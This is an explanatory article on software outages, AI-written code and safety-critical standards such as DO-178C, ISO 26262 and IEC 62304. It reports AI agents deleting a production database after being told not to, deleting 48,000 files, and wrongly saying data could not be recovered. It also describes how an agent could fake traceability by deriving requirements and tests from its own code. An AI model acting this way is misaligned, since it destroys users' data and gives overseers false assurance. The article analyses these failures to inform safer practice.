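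The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide on 13 November after technicians installed a router in Arkansas on a flawed fibre-optic line. They had failed to install it in October. The head of the FAA told Congress that this time a technician forced the installation through despite configuration problems (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The router set off a flood of messages that disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres. More experience might have helped, but nothing in the FAA's account involves AI-written code.

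Microsoft's failure is more instructive for software. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email service. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were out of action, according to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026).

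A July update introduced the defect, which did no visible damage for over three months. By then, engineers couldn't fix it by simply reversing the latest change. Microsoft insists that AI didn't cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Woodruff, who argues that developers are shipping AI-written code too fast to review it, accepts this and concedes that critics can't point to a single outage caused by such code.

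That concession weakens the case that AI-written code is already causing major failures. But the three-month delay means that code merged in the autumn of 2026 could contain defects that nobody will notice until 2027. An outage with no AI involved also shows that conventional development lets serious defects through. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, makes a similar point about AWS's large outage of October 2025, whose published cause was a timing fault in automated software. Hall warns that blaming AI for every outage hides the mechanism that needs repair.

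AI may have contributed to the NSA and bank outages in a different way. Models now find security flaws very quickly, and organisations hurry to repair them before attackers find them too. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched repairs of such flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, attributes the same explanation to three anonymous people familiar with private talks in Congress. Neither account establishes who or what wrote the repairs.

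Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a repair "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." The invoicing company's reviewer was in the same position. Another security specialist considers the outages a necessary harm, much as closing a cracked bridge is better than letting it collapse. The rush to fix flaws may ease if AI has already exposed the worst ones.

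### When AI handles the outage

Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats during the outage, because the data they needed was spread among several tools. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to diagnose them. Agents are well suited to this because they can search many records at once.

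Engineers learn how a system behaves partly by repairing it, so if agents handle the routine failures, people will have had less practice when they face the hard ones. Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators.

According to Stokel-Walker, 93% of the engineering leaders in Undo's survey said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue. The Replit case shows why it helps to have someone who can doubt the AI's answer. The agent said recovery was impossible, and Lemkin got the data back only because the attempt went ahead anyway.

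There is no direct evidence yet that engineers who use AI for incidents become worse at handling them, but aviation offers a precedent. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automated flight systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from a dangerous situation. Software teams could likewise regularly practise recovering from simulated outages, sometimes without AI. They could also have an engineer write down a suspected cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis. That would take a few minutes, so it makes more sense in small incidents than in a national outage.

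### What safety standards require

By early December 2026, no one had publicly traced a death or injury to AI-written code. Crashes involving self-driving software are a separate matter because the question there is how the system drove, not whether a model wrote its code.

Between 1985 and 1987, software errors caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine, whose hardware safety locks had kept a similar fault from hurting anyone. A coding agent could make the same mistake by copying a working function without knowing which safeguards it relied on.

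Companies that make such software usually follow standards that set stricter requirements for more dangerous systems:

| Standard | Applies to | Categories | Strictest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software on aircraft | Levels A to E | A, where a failure could be catastrophic |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Safety levels A to D | D, for the highest risk |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Classes A to C | C, where death or serious injury is possible |

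All three rely on traceability, a record that connects each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Suppose a drug pump has to stop within two seconds if its tube is blocked. An inspector should be able to follow that requirement to the relevant function and to a test with a blocked tube. In aviation, the record must also connect code back to requirements, and developers must justify or remove any code that serves none. Models that add unnecessary code would therefore create extra work.

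DO-178C also requires independent verification, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. Level A has 71 objectives, and 30 of them need this independence. The tests must also exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program lets an aircraft's thrust reversers open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Level A testing has to show that each condition matters on its own, which takes at least three tests:

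| Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

This method finds conditions that have no effect, but it can't find one the author forgot, because it measures only the code that exists. The invoicing company's reminder job could pass such a test without checking for a missing date. Only a requirement about undated invoices would reveal the omission.

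Some accidents begin with faulty requirements rather than coding errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software largely did what its designers had specified, but the design relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings.

### How AI-written code fits the standards

None of these standards bans AI-written code. The most important distinction is between using AI to write the code and using it to replace some of the checking.

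Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification (formal evidence that it can be trusted) if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A company can let a model write a function without qualifying the model, as long as people do all the usual checks on the result. If the company wants to skip a check because the model did it, the company has to qualify the model for that purpose. That would be very hard with a large language model because its answers can vary and its developer may replace it within months.

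Under ISO 26262, a company judges whether a tool could introduce or miss a dangerous error, and how likely it is that someone would detect that error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. A carmaker could use a coding agent on this basis, but it would be relying on people to notice the agent's mistakes. The experiments on hidden faults suggest that companies could easily overestimate how likely that is, although the strict testing of safety-critical code gives them more help than participants in those experiments had.

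IEC 62304 puts more weight on managing risk throughout the software's life and less on qualifying tools. Medical device makers also have to follow broader quality rules. Since February 2026, American regulations have incorporated ISO 13485, which requires companies to validate the software used in their quality systems in proportion to its risk.

Regulators have paid more attention to AI inside products than to AI that writes ordinary code. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, including their training data and performance after release. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation systems. Neither document creates a separate approval route for conventional code written by a model, so the existing rules apply to it.

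This arrangement suits AI in some ways, because models need precise requirements and extensive tests to do well, as the rebuilt programs in MirrorCode showed. But in strictly regulated software, checking and documentation can cost far more than writing the code, so a company that keeps every check will save less by using AI than an ordinary software firm. It will also be tempted to have the model produce the paperwork.

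An agent could defeat the purpose of traceability by writing a function and then deriving the requirement and the test from it. All the links will be in place, but they will only show that the code does what it does. Independent checking means little if a second copy of the same model does it, because the standards assumed that different people would write and check the code. Companies can avoid much of this by having qualified people approve the requirements before an agent sees them.

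### What incidents can prove

One confirmed incident proves that a failure is possible. The Replit deletion, for example, proved that an agent can make changes even after being told not to. Engineers can also learn from a detailed account how a failure happens and which safeguard would have prevented it, which is often more useful to them than an average.

Incident counts alone can't show how often failures happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, which may bias its count, but even a perfect count wouldn't give a failure rate without the total number of tasks. If agents had carried out a million tasks, 188 failures would be about one in 5,300, and if they had carried out a billion, about one in 5.3 million. Estimating the rate requires company and repository data that also includes changes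 that caused no problems.

Public cases also overrepresent dramatic failures, such as one agent destroying a database and then writing an apology, or another deleting 48,000 of a developer's files, as described in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A wrong total that goes unnoticed for a year is less likely to be reported. Reports contain errors too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Mallett's article wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

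The absence of recorded deaths is reassuring, but only up to a point. Accident reports don't routinely identify whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, and much safety-critical software takes years to reach users. Even a complete record would leave room for rare failures. If *n* independent changes have caused no serious harm, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record is about:

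**3 ÷ n**

After 10,000 changes without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 10,000 changes is about 5%.

This method is impractical for aircraft. Regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that from experience alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by 10,000 aircraft. Any change to the software during that time would weaken the evidence. Aviation authorities therefore examine how a company specified, wrote and checked its software, and a model's good record so far can't replace that examination.
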